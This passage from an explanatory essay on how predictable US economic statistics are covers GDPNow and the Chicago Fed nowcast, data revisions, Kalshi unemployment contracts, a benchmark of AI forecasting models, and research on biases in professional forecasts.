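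With so little persistence, forecasting skill fades quickly. If the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next is 0.3, and a forecaster has only past growth to go on, the best forecast explains 9% of the variation one quarter ahead, 0.8% two quarters ahead and practically nothing after that. The forecaster should therefore soon predict roughly average growth for later quarters, and professional forecasters do something similar. *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Doelp, 2023) shows that the panel's near-term forecasts vary the most and its forecasts for later quarters are more stable.

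This also explains why the panel beats a no-change forecast of GDP growth so easily. If growth a year from now is unrelated to growth today, always predicting the average has half the mean squared error of a no-change forecast, so its relative RMSE is √½, or about 0.71. The panel's relative RMSE at four quarters was 0.74, so someone who knew only the average growth rate could have done about as well.

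### The Atlanta Fed's nowcast

Forecasters do much better on a quarter that has just ended. The best-known public nowcast is GDPNow, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. It divides GDP into 13 parts and estimates each from monthly data, imitating the methods of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official figure. For most business construction, for example, the equation is:

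growth in the GDP component = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in monthly construction spending

The two series have a correlation of 0.97, and most of the monthly data arrive before the GDP report, so this part is easy to forecast, while inventories and trade are harder.

The Atlanta Fed's final GDPNow estimates of GDP growth missed the BEA's first estimates by an average of 0.77 percentage points from 2011 to mid-2025, with a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 1.17, according to the bank's *GDPNow* page. When the bank ran the model on past data from 2000 to 2013, the RMSE was 1.15, about half the standard deviation of growth. This means about a quarter of the variation in growth remained unexplained just before the announcement, even with nearly all of the monthly data available.

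The Atlanta Fed says there is no compelling evidence that its GDPNow model is more accurate than professional forecasters. For forecasts made at similar times from 2011 to 2016, the Atlanta Fed (2016) reported an average error of 0.56 percentage points for GDPNow and 0.60 for the *Wall Street Journal* survey. The Atlanta Fed (2022) put both at about 0.5 in the five and a half years before the pandemic. From the start of the pandemic until May 2022, the average error was 1.9 for the model and 1.7 for the survey. The model is sometimes well ahead of other forecasters. BNN Bloomberg describes a quarter in which it pointed to growth of about 5% early on, while much of Wall Street expected a recession.

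GDPNow's error for the first quarter of 2025 was its largest since 2020, partly because BEA treated unusual imports in ways the model did not allow for. Gold imports had surged, and the model subtracted them from GDP, although BEA leaves most such gold out. Higgins, who created GDPNow, introduced a version that corrected for this, but its error was still large. BEA also manually raised its estimate of inventories to account for imports of medicines, which the model could not predict. The model forecast a $97 billion increase in inventories that quarter, and BEA published $160 billion.

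### The outcome itself changes

GDP figures are revised after they are first published, whereas a share's closing price on a given day is final. According to Agyekum and Obese, BEA first reported that GDP shrank at an annual rate of 1.4% in the first quarter of 2022, then revised this to 1.5% a month later and 1.6% the month after that. GDPNow had predicted growth of 0.4%, so its error was 1.8 percentage points against the first estimate and 2.0 against the third.

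Those revisions were small, but later ones can be much bigger because BEA revises past years as tax records and other more complete data come in. *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore, 2024) compares the first figure for each quarter from 1971 to 2019 with the latest one, and in one quarter they differ by more than ten percentage points.

Agyekum and Obese counted how many versions of each monthly or quarterly figure the agencies had published since 2000:

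| Series | Average number of versions |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 1.9 |
| Consumer price index | 5.0 |
| GDP | 10.3 |
| Payrolls | 12.9 |

A statistic can be revised often without changing much. The consumer price index has five versions on average, but the revisions typically move annual inflation by only about 0.1 point. The unemployment rate is revised mostly when the Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its seasonal adjustment once a year. The underlying survey answers don't change, so any sampling error remains, and small revisions don't show that the first figure was right.

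### Payroll revisions

The monthly payroll figure comes from a survey of almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies. Baker (2026) explains in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that the survey misses job losses at companies that didn't reply because they had closed, as well as jobs at new companies that aren't yet in the sample. In the annual benchmark revision, the Bureau compares the survey with unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every job, and corrects the level of employment for March.

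The latest benchmark revision is small. In its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had counted 79,000 too many jobs in March 2026, or 0.1% of the total. The final figure is due in February 2027. The previous year's revision was much larger. The Bureau first estimated that it had counted 911,000 too many jobs in March 2025 (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2025), and the final correction was 861,000, or 0.5% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Over the ten years before that, the average size of the revision, up or down, was 0.2%, and none exceeded 0.3%.

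These percentages look tiny because they refer to the level of employment, but people forecast the monthly change. Berger (2026) explains in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that the Bureau spreads a revision fairly evenly over the preceding year. The March 2025 revision lowered the seasonally adjusted level by 898,000 jobs, so each month's reported gain had been about 75,000 too high. These errors all went the same way, so they didn't partly cancel out as sampling errors in different months do. Even the small revision for 2026 removed more than a third of the year's job growth. It left an average gain of about 11,000 jobs a month, according to 李 (2026) in *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

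Economists also try to forecast the revisions, but they had little success in 2026. The median forecast of 20 economists was an upward revision of 183,000. Berger, writing the day before the announcement, also thought an upward revision was more likely than a downward one.

The monthly change in payrolls is hard to forecast even before any revision. Sampling gives it a standard error of about 74,000 jobs, slightly more than the average of 71,000 a month that employers added in 2026. Someone who knew the true trend would still typically miss by 74,000. A no-change forecast, which repeats last month's change, would typically miss by about 105,000 if the two months' sampling errors were unrelated, because both errors would contribute to the miss. Predicting the average therefore again has a relative RMSE of 0.71, so an economist who easily beats the no-change forecast on payrolls may not know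 anything specific about next month.

### The missing month

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did no household interviews about October and didn't try to reconstruct the answers afterwards, since people forget what they were doing in a particular week. October 2025 therefore has no official unemployment rate, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. Employers keep payroll records, so the Bureau could still collect October's payroll figures late.

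Forecasters had to work with older data, such as the August unemployment rate that the SPF panel used in November. GDP data were also late, with the first third-quarter estimate released on December 23, according to the Atlanta Fed's calendar. GDPNow's first fourth-quarter nowcast appeared the same day, about a week before the quarter ended, whereas its nowcasts usually start around the end of a quarter's first month.

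When a month is skipped, the no-change forecast has to use data two months old. Under the same assumptions about true changes and sampling error, this raises its RMSE from 0.16 points, the figure for one month ahead, to 0.19.

Missing data also causes problems for researchers. When a shutdown left gaps in the historical data, Doelp filled them from the first later data set that contained the missing values. This works for delayed figures but not for October's unemployment rate, which will never be published. Taking the midpoint of September and November gives an unbroken series, but it uses November's figure in a forecast supposedly made in October. In a real-time test, it's safer to carry September's figure forward and leave October out of the scoring.

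### Which version should count?

Croushore lists five candidates for the "actual" GDP figure: the first estimate, the one published two months later, the first annual revision, the last version before a major overhaul of the accounts, and the latest version. The choice can determine whether a result is statistically significant. He tested whether the SPF panel's errors from 1971 to 2018 were related to three measures of monetary policy, two of which were available to the forecasters at the time. For current-quarter forecasts, all three measures were significant when he used the latest version, but none was with any of the four earlier ones.

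For forecasts further ahead, most of the measures were significant whichever version Croushore used. But he found it difficult to use these relationships to improve the panel's forecasts in real time. Welch and Goyal had similar difficulty with share returns.

Doelp compared the panel with an autoregression on nine series and four versions of the data. For business investment at the longest horizon he tested, the panel's advantage was statistically significant on three versions but not on the first estimate.

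The first estimate is usually the fairest one to judge a forecaster against. It is what consensus forecasts and nowcasts are meant to predict, and it uses the definitions known at the time. Later versions may be closer to the truth, but they can include changes of method that nobody could have foreseen. A later version makes more sense for someone who wants to know how the economy really did, such as a central bank. The researcher should pick a version before seeing the scores, then check whether the others change the answer.

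Revisions to the inputs matter as well as revisions to the outcome. Agyekum and Obese fitted an ordinary regression with nine inputs, including GDP growth. At twelve months, its R² against a no-change forecast was 31% with revised inputs and −3% with real-time ones. Some of that gap may be artificial, because their largest "revision" to annual GDP growth is 15 percentage points, which looks more like a change in the base year for prices than new information about the economy. For models that used only inflation and unemployment, the choice between revised and real-time data made almost no difference.

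### A ranking

The ranking below uses Stark's tests of the SPF panel's forecasts four quarters ahead. It is based on how much lower the panel's RMSE was than that of the more accurate benchmark, either a no-change forecast or an autoregression.

| Statistic | Harder benchmark | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | No-change | 23% |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | No-change | 6% |
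| GDP growth | Autoregression | 5% |

Inflation and GDP growth score about the same, and either improvement could be luck. Housing starts probably rank near the bottom too, since the panel's forecasts were hard to distinguish from no-change forecasts. Payroll growth has no comparable score, but it is probably much less forecastable than unemployment because each month's figure contains so much sampling error.

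Inflation's place in the ranking is the least certain. At twelve months, gradient boosting had a relative RMSE of 0.61, meaning its error was 39% lower than the benchmark's. If that result holds on new data, inflation would rank first.

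## What happens when people can trade on the unemployment figure itself?

Since 2021 people have been able to bet on the US unemployment rate at Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange. Samuelson's argument applies to the price of the bet, not to the rate itself, which should be as predictable as before. The price is also a forecast of the rate, and it has been about as accurate as the economists' consensus. But since 2022 neither has been much more accurate than a forecast that simply repeats the previous month's figure.

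### How the contracts work

A typical example is Kalshi's *Unemployment in January 2026?* (2026). One contract paid $1 if the seasonally adjusted rate for January was above 3.8% and nothing otherwise, and Kalshi listed others with different thresholds. Trading opened on January 9. The rate was 4.3%, so on February 11 the "above 4.2%" contract paid $1 and the "above 4.3%" contract paid nothing.

If we ignore risk, someone who thinks an outcome has a 60% chance should pay up to 60 cents for a contract on it, so we can read the price as a probability. One threshold gives only one probability, but several give a whole distribution. With made-up prices for four thresholds:

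| Contract | Price | What the prices imply |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | 4.0% or lower: 1 − 0.96 = 4% |
| Above 4.0% | $0.96 | Exactly 4.1%: 0.96 − 0.78 = 18% |
| Above 4.1% | $0.78 | Exactly 4.2%: 0.78 − 0.35 = 43% |
| Above 4.2% | $0.35 | Exactly 4.3%: 0.35 − 0.08 = 27% |
| Above 4.3% | $0.08 | 4.4% or higher: 8% |

The subtraction works because "above 4.1%" and "above 4.2%" pay out in the same cases except when the rate is exactly 4.2%. The most likely rate (the mode) and the median are both 4.2%. If we count the two ends as 4.0% and 4.4%, the mean is 4.22%.

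In an undated commentary, Interactive Brokers compared a Reuters poll of economists with prices in its own prediction market. All 67 forecast an unemployment rate between 4.1% and 4.3%, with a median of 4.2%. The contracts for 4%, 4.2% and 4.4% cost $0.92, $0.49 and $0.04. If they paid out when the rate was above the threshold, the $0.49 price implied a 49% chance that it would exceed the economists' median.

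Real prices are messier than the ones in the table. If nobody has traded "above 4.3%" since last week, its price may be out of date and higher than today's price for "above 4.2%", which would imply a negative probability that the figure is 4.3%. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) deal with this by starting at the most likely outcome and working outwards, so that an old price for an unlikely outcome can't distort the rest.

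The contracts pay on the first published figure. The terms of a contract on the March 2026 rate, which the data site Struct reproduces, exclude later revisions. Kalshi bans trading by employees of the agency that publishes the figure and by anyone else with inside information. The exchange also needs a deadline in case the figure is never published, as happened for October 2025.

### The first auctions

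In his 1993 book *Macro Markets*, the economist Robert Shiller proposed securities tied to the long-term path of the economy. Shares are claims on only a small part of a country's future income, and he wanted people to be able to insure themselves against the rest of the risk. A builder could, for example, buy a contract that pays out if unemployment rises over the next five years.

The markets that banks set up covered a much shorter period. In October 2002, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began holding auctions of "Economic Derivatives", usually on the morning of a data release. In *Macroeconomic Derivatives* (2007), Gürkaynak and Wolfers studied roughly the first two and a half years. The auctions covered US payrolls, retail sales, new claims for unemployment benefit, a survey of business confidence among manufacturers, and euro-area inflation. The banks later added GDP and the trade balance.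 They did not offer auctions on the unemployment rate, so those on payrolls and new benefit claims are the closest we have.

Each auction offered 10 to 20 thresholds and worked like betting on horses. All the money went into a pool, and the winners shared it in proportion to the number of contracts they held. A buyer didn't need to find a seller for that particular outcome, because everyone who bet on a different outcome in effect took the other side.

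Gürkaynak and Wolfers compared the mean of the market's distribution with the average forecast from a survey of about 30 economists. They divided the errors by the typical size of the survey's errors in earlier years, so that 1 is a normal miss:

| Release | Number of auctions | Market's average error | Survey's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | 33 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Business confidence | 30 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
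| Retail sales (excluding cars) | 26 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| New jobless claims | 64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| All | 153 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The market did slightly better on every release, but the difference was not statistically significant even with all 153 combined. For payrolls, the difference was about 2,000 jobs, compared with a typical error of around 85,000.

They also asked whether the survey was of any use to someone who already knew the market price, by fitting:

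actual figure = a + b × market forecast + c × survey forecast

If the market forecast contains everything useful in the survey, b should be about 1 and c about 0. Across all four releases, b was 1.25 and c was −0.24, with standard errors of about 0.3, so the survey added nothing detectable. For payrolls alone, the estimates were similar (1.06 and −0.14), but the standard errors were much larger (0.78 and 0.89). With only 33 releases and two nearly identical forecasts, the payroll data can't show which forecast was better.

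Traders also had later information, because the economists answered the survey up to a week before the release and the auctions took place on the day. Gürkaynak and Wolfers adjusted for movements in share and bond prices between the survey and the auction and got much the same result, but this adjustment would miss news relevant only to, say, retail sales. I would guess that a survey taken on the same morning would have narrowed an already small gap.

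### Kalshi against the consensus, and against last month

Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's prices with the consensus forecast from the financial data company Bloomberg, for releases since 2022. They didn't include a no-change forecast, so the first row below adds one, using the unemployment rates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published for January 2022 to December 2025, except October 2025, which has no published rate. All errors are in percentage points, for forecasts on the day of the release.

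| Unemployment forecast | Average absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the last published rate | 0.113 | 0.138 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.109 | 0.132 |
| Kalshi mean | 0.117 | 0.136 |
| Kalshi median | 0.107 | 0.132 |
| Kalshi mode | 0.107 | 0.135 |

(The months may not match theirs exactly, but it makes little difference. Stopping in June 2025 gives 0.110 and 0.136 for the no-change forecast.)

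Over 47 months, Kalshi's median forecast was closer to the reported unemployment rate than the consensus was, by an average of 0.002 percentage points. That adds up to about 0.1 points, the same as if Kalshi had been that much closer in one month and tied with the consensus in the rest. Diercks and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, which is unsurprising given how small the gap is.

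More surprisingly, an error of 0.107 points is roughly what anyone could have achieved by copying the unemployment rate from the previous jobs report. By average absolute error, the consensus beat that no-change forecast by 0.004 points, and Kalshi's mean did worse. The consensus's squared error was about 8% lower, which could easily be luck.

The RMSE of 0.132 is almost the same as the roughly 0.13 points we would expect from sampling error alone, so the result doesn't mean the economists and traders were bad at their jobs. The period was also calm, and the rate never moved by more than 0.3 points from one report to the next.

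Kalshi did better on inflation. For the annual change in consumer prices, its median missed by 0.063 points on average and the consensus by 0.081, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The RMSE of Kalshi's mean was 20% lower than the consensus's, a difference significant at the 5% level. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the two didn't differ significantly. With three series, three versions of the Kalshi forecast and two measures of error, one or two good results are weak evidence. Still, it's plausible that traders gain something from being able to react up to the last minute.

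Diercks and colleagues report that, by the day before each Fed meeting since 2022, the median and mode of Kalshi's forecasts had always matched the Fed's decision. Interest rate futures did not always match it, but the difference comes from one meeting. In September 2024 the Fed cut rates by half a point, which Kalshi's traders had thought more likely than a quarter-point cut.

Kalshi's prices are probably more useful well before a release, because people trade the contracts for weeks, while the Bloomberg consensus appears only shortly beforehand. The prices also give probabilities for unemployment, which no actively traded market did before Kalshi.

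### Small markets and risk premiums

Trading volume in Kalshi's contracts on the Fed's interest rate has been close to 100 million for a single meeting. Contracts on economic data attract far less money. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* reports totals on Polymarket, a rival site, of about $308,000 for the March 2026 unemployment rate, $455,000 for GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 and $69,000 for inflation in January 2026. Struct counted 278 traders and about $40,000 on a March unemployment rate of exactly 4.2%.

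Traders in markets this small can't earn enough to pay for much research. Even a forecaster who earned 5% on every dollar traded in the March unemployment market would have made only about $15,000, which isn't much for someone who has to buy data and build a model. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning implies that some mispricing should survive. It's perhaps a little surprising that the prices are as good as they are, though traders can start from the economists' consensus, which is free.

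Some mispricing comes from Kalshi's rules. A contract can't trade below 1 cent, so a contract on an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance costs at least ten times what it is worth. This hardly affects the median, but it makes Kalshi a poor source for the probability of extreme outcomes, such as a jump of a full percentage point in one month.

Risk premiums could also separate prices from probabilities. Gürkaynak and Wolfers work out how large the effect should be. Suppose an event has probability p, and an extra dollar is worth m times as much to investors if the event happens as if it doesn't. The price of a contract that pays $1 in that event is then:

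price = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

When m is 1, the price equals the probability. If the event leaves investors with a fraction β of their wealth, then under a standard assumption about their preferences, m equals β^(−γ), where γ is their risk aversion. A γ of 5 is considered to be at the upper end of what most economists find plausible.

A disappointing payroll figure typically lowered share prices by about 0.37% in their data. If investors' wealth falls by the same proportion and their coefficient of relative risk aversion is 5, a dollar is worth about 1.9% more to them after a disappointing figure. A contract that pays $1 if the figure disappoints should therefore cost 50.5 cents when the chance of that is 50%. They calculate that premiums of this kind would shift the market's average payroll forecast by only about 1,600 jobs, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

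The price of a contract of the kind Shiller wanted could be much further from the probability of the event it covers. Suppose there's a 15% chance of a severe recession that costs investors 30% of their wealth. With γ at 5, a contract that pays $1 if the recession happens should cost 51 cents, and even with γ at 1 it should cost 20 cents. Anyone who read the first price as a probability would think the recession more likely than not. The formula assumes that one typical investor bears the whole loss and can trade freely, which doesn't describe Kalshi's mostly small customers well. Even so, the prices of long-dated contracts on unemployment would need much more careful reading than those of contracts that expire tomorrow.

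Diercks and colleagues checked whether Kalshi's probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred. The probabilities were roughly right, except that low unemployment and low inflation occurred slightly more often than the prices implied. A risk premium would produce this pattern, but so would traders being too pessimistic in these years. Professional forecasters, who had no money at stake, were too pessimistic in 2023.

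### The profitable part is the surprise

Most of the money that depends on the jobs report is in shares and bonds, not in these contracts. Share and bond prices already reflect the consensus forecast when the report comes out, so only the difference from that forecast is worth predicting.

Even someone who knew the surprise in advance would need to predict how shares would react to it. In *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News* (2005), John Boyd, Jian Hu and Ravi Jagannathan found that news of rising unemployment usually raises share prices when the economy is growing and lowers them in a recession. Higher unemployment suggests lower interest rates, which raise share prices, and lower profits, which reduce them. The interest rate effect is stronger in expansions, and the profit effect is stronger in recessions.

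If we average over good times and bad, the two reactions should partly cancel, and recent data fit this. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* estimates how futures on the S&P 500 moved from five minutes before a release to 30 minutes after it, between 2010 and October 2025. The effects of an unexpectedly high figure, by one standard deviation, were:

| Release | Change in S&P 500 futures (%) | Standard error |
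|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | −0.112 | 0.016 |
| Manufacturing survey | +0.104 | 0.015 |
| Payrolls | +0.049 | 0.015 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.015 | 0.018 |

The effect of unemployment is indistinguishable from zero, and it changes sign without the data from March to December 2020. The payroll effect is much smaller than the 0.37% that Gürkaynak and Wolfers found for 2002–2005. This may be partly because the later standard deviation includes the very large forecast errors of 2020, so an ordinary surprise is now only a fraction of a standard deviation.

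With the older payroll figure, the average movement is about 0.3%. A trader who guessed the direction of the surprise correctly 60% of the time would gain 0.3% on six releases out of ten and lose 0.3% on the other four, for an average gain of 0.06% per release before costs. That is about 0.7% a year for half an hour's exposure a month, and she could use futures to multiply it several times. With the unemployment figure from the table, the same skill would earn about 0.002% per release, and trading costs would probably exceed that.

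So the shortage of people getting rich from payroll forecasts is decent evidence that payroll surprises are hard to predict, but it's hardly evidence that surprises in the unemployment rate are. The direct comparisons with the consensus are more informative.

### Can AI agents beat the consensus?

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* introduces one such comparison, a test called LiveMacroEval. Four AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3) searched the web and produced a new nowcast every hour for 16 US statistics, until each release. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026.

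The main score uses share prices to decide which mistakes matter. The difference between a model's forecast and the Bloomberg consensus is the surprise that the model predicts. Multiplying this by the effects in the table above gives a predicted movement in the S&P 500, which the score compares with the actual one. The consensus predicts no surprise and therefore no movement. Then:

score = (consensus's squared error − model's squared error) ÷ (sum of the two)

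A score of zero means a tie with the consensus. GPT-5 scored 0.004, the Qwen models −0.028 and −0.122, Claude −0.029, and a simple statistical extrapolation −0.118. GPT-5's squared error was 0.8% lower than the consensus's, which is a tie for practical purposes.

For the labor market, every model scored within about 0.03 of zero, but that score mostly reflects payroll forecasts. It weights each statistic by the square of its effect on share prices, and unemployment has such a small effect that payrolls carry about 92% of the combined weight. A model could therefore forecast unemployment very badly with little effect on its score. The larger Qwen model's forecasts were roughly that bad, at 3.9% for both February and March 2026, when the actual rates were 4.4% and 4.3%.

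A second score measures unemployment forecasts directly, through simulated bets at Polymarket's prices. Every hour, each forecaster put $1 on the rate it predicted. At a price of 20 cents, $1 buys five contracts and returns $5 if the forecast is right. Claude did best over the February and March releases. GPT-5 lost money, and the Bloomberg consensus and both Qwen models lost every dollar they staked.

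The consensus's total loss doesn't show how large its errors were, because a forecast that is off by a tenth of a point loses as much as one that is off by five points. Claude's win is also weak evidence, because the bets were placed every hour but depended on only two releases.

In July and August 2026 the researchers tried a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, in which one did the research and another checked it. The team scored 0.020, while a single agent scored −0.080. The single agent's predicted surprises were too large on average and in the right direction only 38% of the time. The team's were about a quarter as large and in the right direction 54% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from staying closer to the consensus.

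Much stronger models have appeared since these four, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now. A better model could well beat the consensus on inflation or retail sales, but it has less room to do so on unemployment in a calm year because of sampling error.

### The Chicago Fed's nowcast

The best evidence that someone can beat the consensus forecast for unemployment comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) describes a nowcast that the bank publishes twice before each jobs report, about 7 to 10 days ahead and again a day or two ahead.

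The method builds on the flow model of Barnichon and Nekarda. It has three steps:

1. Combine 13 series to estimate how quickly people are losing and finding jobs. They include jobless claims, Google searches about unemployment, online job advertisements, surveys of workers and the Bloomberg consensus itself.
2. Work out the unemployment rate towards which those two flows are heading.
3. Use the change in that rate to predict the change in the official one, starting from the assumption that nothing will change and moving away from it only as far as past data justify.

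In a test on data from 2018 to 2026, the nowcast was more accurate than both the no-change forecast and the Bloomberg consensus. The gains were largest during the pandemic, when claims and searches jumped weeks before the official figures could show the rise in unemployment.

This suggests that the economists leave some information unused, at least when unemployment is moving fast. It doesn't show that the model could replace them, because their consensus is one of its inputs. The test was also easier than forecasting in real time, because Brave and colleagues chose the 13 series knowing which had turned out to be useful. Several of the series start no earlier than late 2020, so the model's success in the pandemic must rest mainly on a few older ones such as jobless claims.

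The published forecasts are too few to settle the matter. An early version gave 4.24% for May 2025. The Chicago Fed notes that this was right in line with the actual rate, but the consensus forecast of 4.2% was also correct after rounding, as was a forecast that simply repeated April's 4.2%. According to GlobeSt's *Chicago Fed Debuts Unemployment Tracker as Government Data Credibility Weakens* (2025), the first regular release gave a 71% chance that September's rate would be within 0.1 points of August's 4.3%, and the actual rate was 4.4%.

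November 2025 was a harder test, because there was no October figure to start from. investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025) reported a Chicago Fed nowcast of 4.44%, with risks tilted towards a higher rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published 4.6%, so the nowcast was 0.16 percentage points too low. Repeating September's 4.4% would have been 0.2 points too low. In the simulated bets on February and March 2026, following the Chicago Fed's nowcast lost money, though less than following the consensus.

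### How predictable is the surprise?

In ordinary months, the surprise in the unemployment rate is probably close to unpredictable, because sampling error can explain nearly all of the consensus forecast's typical error.

Sampling error may be slightly predictable, since an unusually high reading should tend to be followed by a lower one. From 2022 to 2025, a rise in the published rate was more often followed by a fall than by another rise, and the correlation between one monthly change and the next was about −0.2. Forecasting a partial reversal would have cut the no-change forecast's squared error by roughly 5%, even with the size of the reversal chosen in hindsight. The consensus forecast cut it by about 8%, so its small advantage may need no explanation beyond these reversals.

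Payroll surprises don't look much easier to predict. Gürkaynak and Wolfers tried to predict the errors in a survey of economists from the survey's forecasts, its previous errors, the market's forecasts, and recent share prices and interest rates. They succeeded for jobless claims, retail sales and business confidence, but not for payrolls, which economists watch most closely. The survey's payroll forecasts were about 34,000 jobs too high on average between 2002 and 2005, but with 33 releases even that could have been chance.

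The best time to look for a predictable surprise in the unemployment figure is when weekly jobless claims are moving a lot and unemployment is changing quickly. Economists who have been right for years by forecasting little change may then be slow to adjust. Such months are rare, so it would be hard to make a living by trading on them.

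## Do findings about asset-price predictability carry over to official statistics?

Some findings carry over, mostly those about method. Relationships that change over time spoil forecasts of both unemployment and share returns, and averaging several forecasts helps with both. But share prices are hard to forecast mainly because investors trade on whatever they can foresee, which moves the price, and trading can't move a survey estimate of unemployment in the same way. A central bank can have a similar effect on unemployment by acting on its forecasts, though more slowly and only when it dislikes what it foresees.

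### Errors that nobody trades away

A published predictor of share returns tends to weaken, partly because investors trade on it. Mistakes in economists' forecasts could last much longer. The consensus isn't a price, so an economist who is slow to revise doesn't lose money to a quicker one. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, looked for mistakes of this kind in the SPF panel's forecasts of inflation over the coming year. They asked whether the panel's latest revision predicts its error:

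actual inflation − forecast = a + β × (forecast − previous quarter's forecast) + error

If the panel made full use of the available information, β would be zero, but the estimate was about 1.2. When the panel raised its forecast by half a point, inflation averaged about 0.6 points above the new forecast.

This needn't mean that any of the economists was foolish. Suppose each has slightly different and imperfect information, and sensibly gives it a weight of G and her old forecast a weight of 1 − G. The panel as a whole then closes only a fraction G of the gap between its old forecast and the one that everybody's information together would justify. The rest of the gap remains as an error, so:

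β = (1 − G) ÷ G

A β of 1.2 implies that G is about 0.45.

Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression for unemployment and inflation three quarters ahead. The slopes, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Forecast | 1968–2017 | 1984–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.74 (0.23) | 0.81 (0.31) |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.53 (0.42) | 0.29 (0.19) |

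They also compared each panelist's revisions with her own errors. Imperfect information alone should give a slope of zero, because a sensible person's revision shouldn't predict her own mistake. For unemployment the slope was 0.32, so individual economists also seem to have revised their forecasts too slowly.

Professional forecasters may be as slow to revise their forecasts of market prices as their forecasts of official statistics. In *Direct Evidence on Sticky Information from the Revision Behavior of Professional Forecasters*, Mitchell and Pearce (2015) followed the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s monthly survey from 2003 to 2013. The economists left their unemployment forecasts unchanged 30% to 45% of the time, and their forecasts of the 10-year Treasury yield, which moves every day, about a third of the time. Some of this is presumably harmless, since a month's news often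 doesn't justify moving a forecast by a tenth of a point. Mitchell and Pearce found only weak evidence that economists who revised more often were more accurate.

The main objection to Coibion and Gorodnichenko's result is that the pattern appears only in some periods. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes a 2025 working paper with Roman Frydman that splits the inflation forecasts by period. The slope was 1.12 in the 1970s, narrowly missing statistical significance, and 0.07 from 1980 to 2019. When they estimated from the data the dates at which the slope changed, it was significantly positive only from the spring of 1972 to early 1974. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), from the same newsletter, reports that a 2026 study by Stillwagon also reverses the original conclusions once it allows for such breaks.

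Frydman and Tabor argue that rational people will make runs of similar errors whenever the economy changes in ways that nobody could have foreseen. A researcher looking back at the 1970s knows that inflation kept rising, but forecasters at the time didn't. I find the objection convincing for inflation, but it doesn't obviously apply to unemployment, for which the slope was slightly larger after 1984 than over the whole period.

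A stable slope in old data still doesn't mean that anyone could have used it. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, applied Welch and Goyal's approach to this question. They corrected each consensus forecast using only the data available at the time, then checked whether the correction helped. Two of their corrections changed the squared errors of forecasts three quarters ahead as follows:

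| Forecast | Adjusting for the latest revision | Adjusting for the average past error |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 25% larger | 3% larger |
| GDP growth | 12% larger | 4% larger |
| Consumer price inflation | 2% smaller | 7% larger |
| Federal Reserve's policy rate | 20% smaller | 6% smaller |
| Three-month Treasury yield | 18% smaller | 13% smaller |
| 10-year Treasury yield | No real change | 30% smaller |

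The errors were most predictable for interest rates, including the yield on a heavily traded bond. Samuelson's argument is about prices, so it doesn't rule out this pattern in a survey of economists. The economists kept expecting a rise while yields fell for decades, but bond traders didn't have to share that mistake. The no-change forecast did at least as well as the SPF panel a year ahead, so correcting the economists' bias may do little more than bring their forecasts back to no-change.

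The correction for revisions would have gone badly wrong on unemployment during the pandemic. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the SPF panel raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2021 from 3.6% to 9.3%. Someone who relied on the slope of 0.74 would have added another 4.2 points (0.74 × 5.7) and predicted 13.5%. The actual rate was 6.2%, so their squared error would have been more than five times the panel's. The correction failed because the panel, which had underreacted for decades, overreacted this time. This episode probably accounts for most of the 25% in the table.

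A different correction looks better at first. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, took the SPF panel's average forecast for the next quarter and added half of its previous error. Leaving out 2020–2022, this lowered the RMSE for unemployment by 14% between 1969 and mid-2025. (With those years included, it raised the RMSE by 16%.)

However, the panelists could not have made this correction. When they forecast the second quarter in mid-February, the average rate for the first quarter isn't known yet, so neither is the error in the last forecast of it. When Liu and Vasnev used the panel's own estimate for the current quarter in place of the actual rate, the improvement shrank to 5%. With the latest error that the panelists could have calculated, it was 1%.

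The errors in unemployment forecasts are probably a little predictable in ordinary times, by perhaps a few percent of the RMSE. Trading hasn't removed this pattern, but it was always small. The panel's record shows that changes in unemployment itself are far more predictable.

### Asset prices as predictors of the economy

A price that is impossible to forecast can still help to forecast something else. Suppose companies' orders collapse in January, share prices fall the same day, and layoffs follow in the spring. Nobody could have predicted the fall in share prices, but anyone can then use it to predict the layoffs.

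But share prices also fall for reasons other than a coming recession. Samuelson joked in 1966 that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions.

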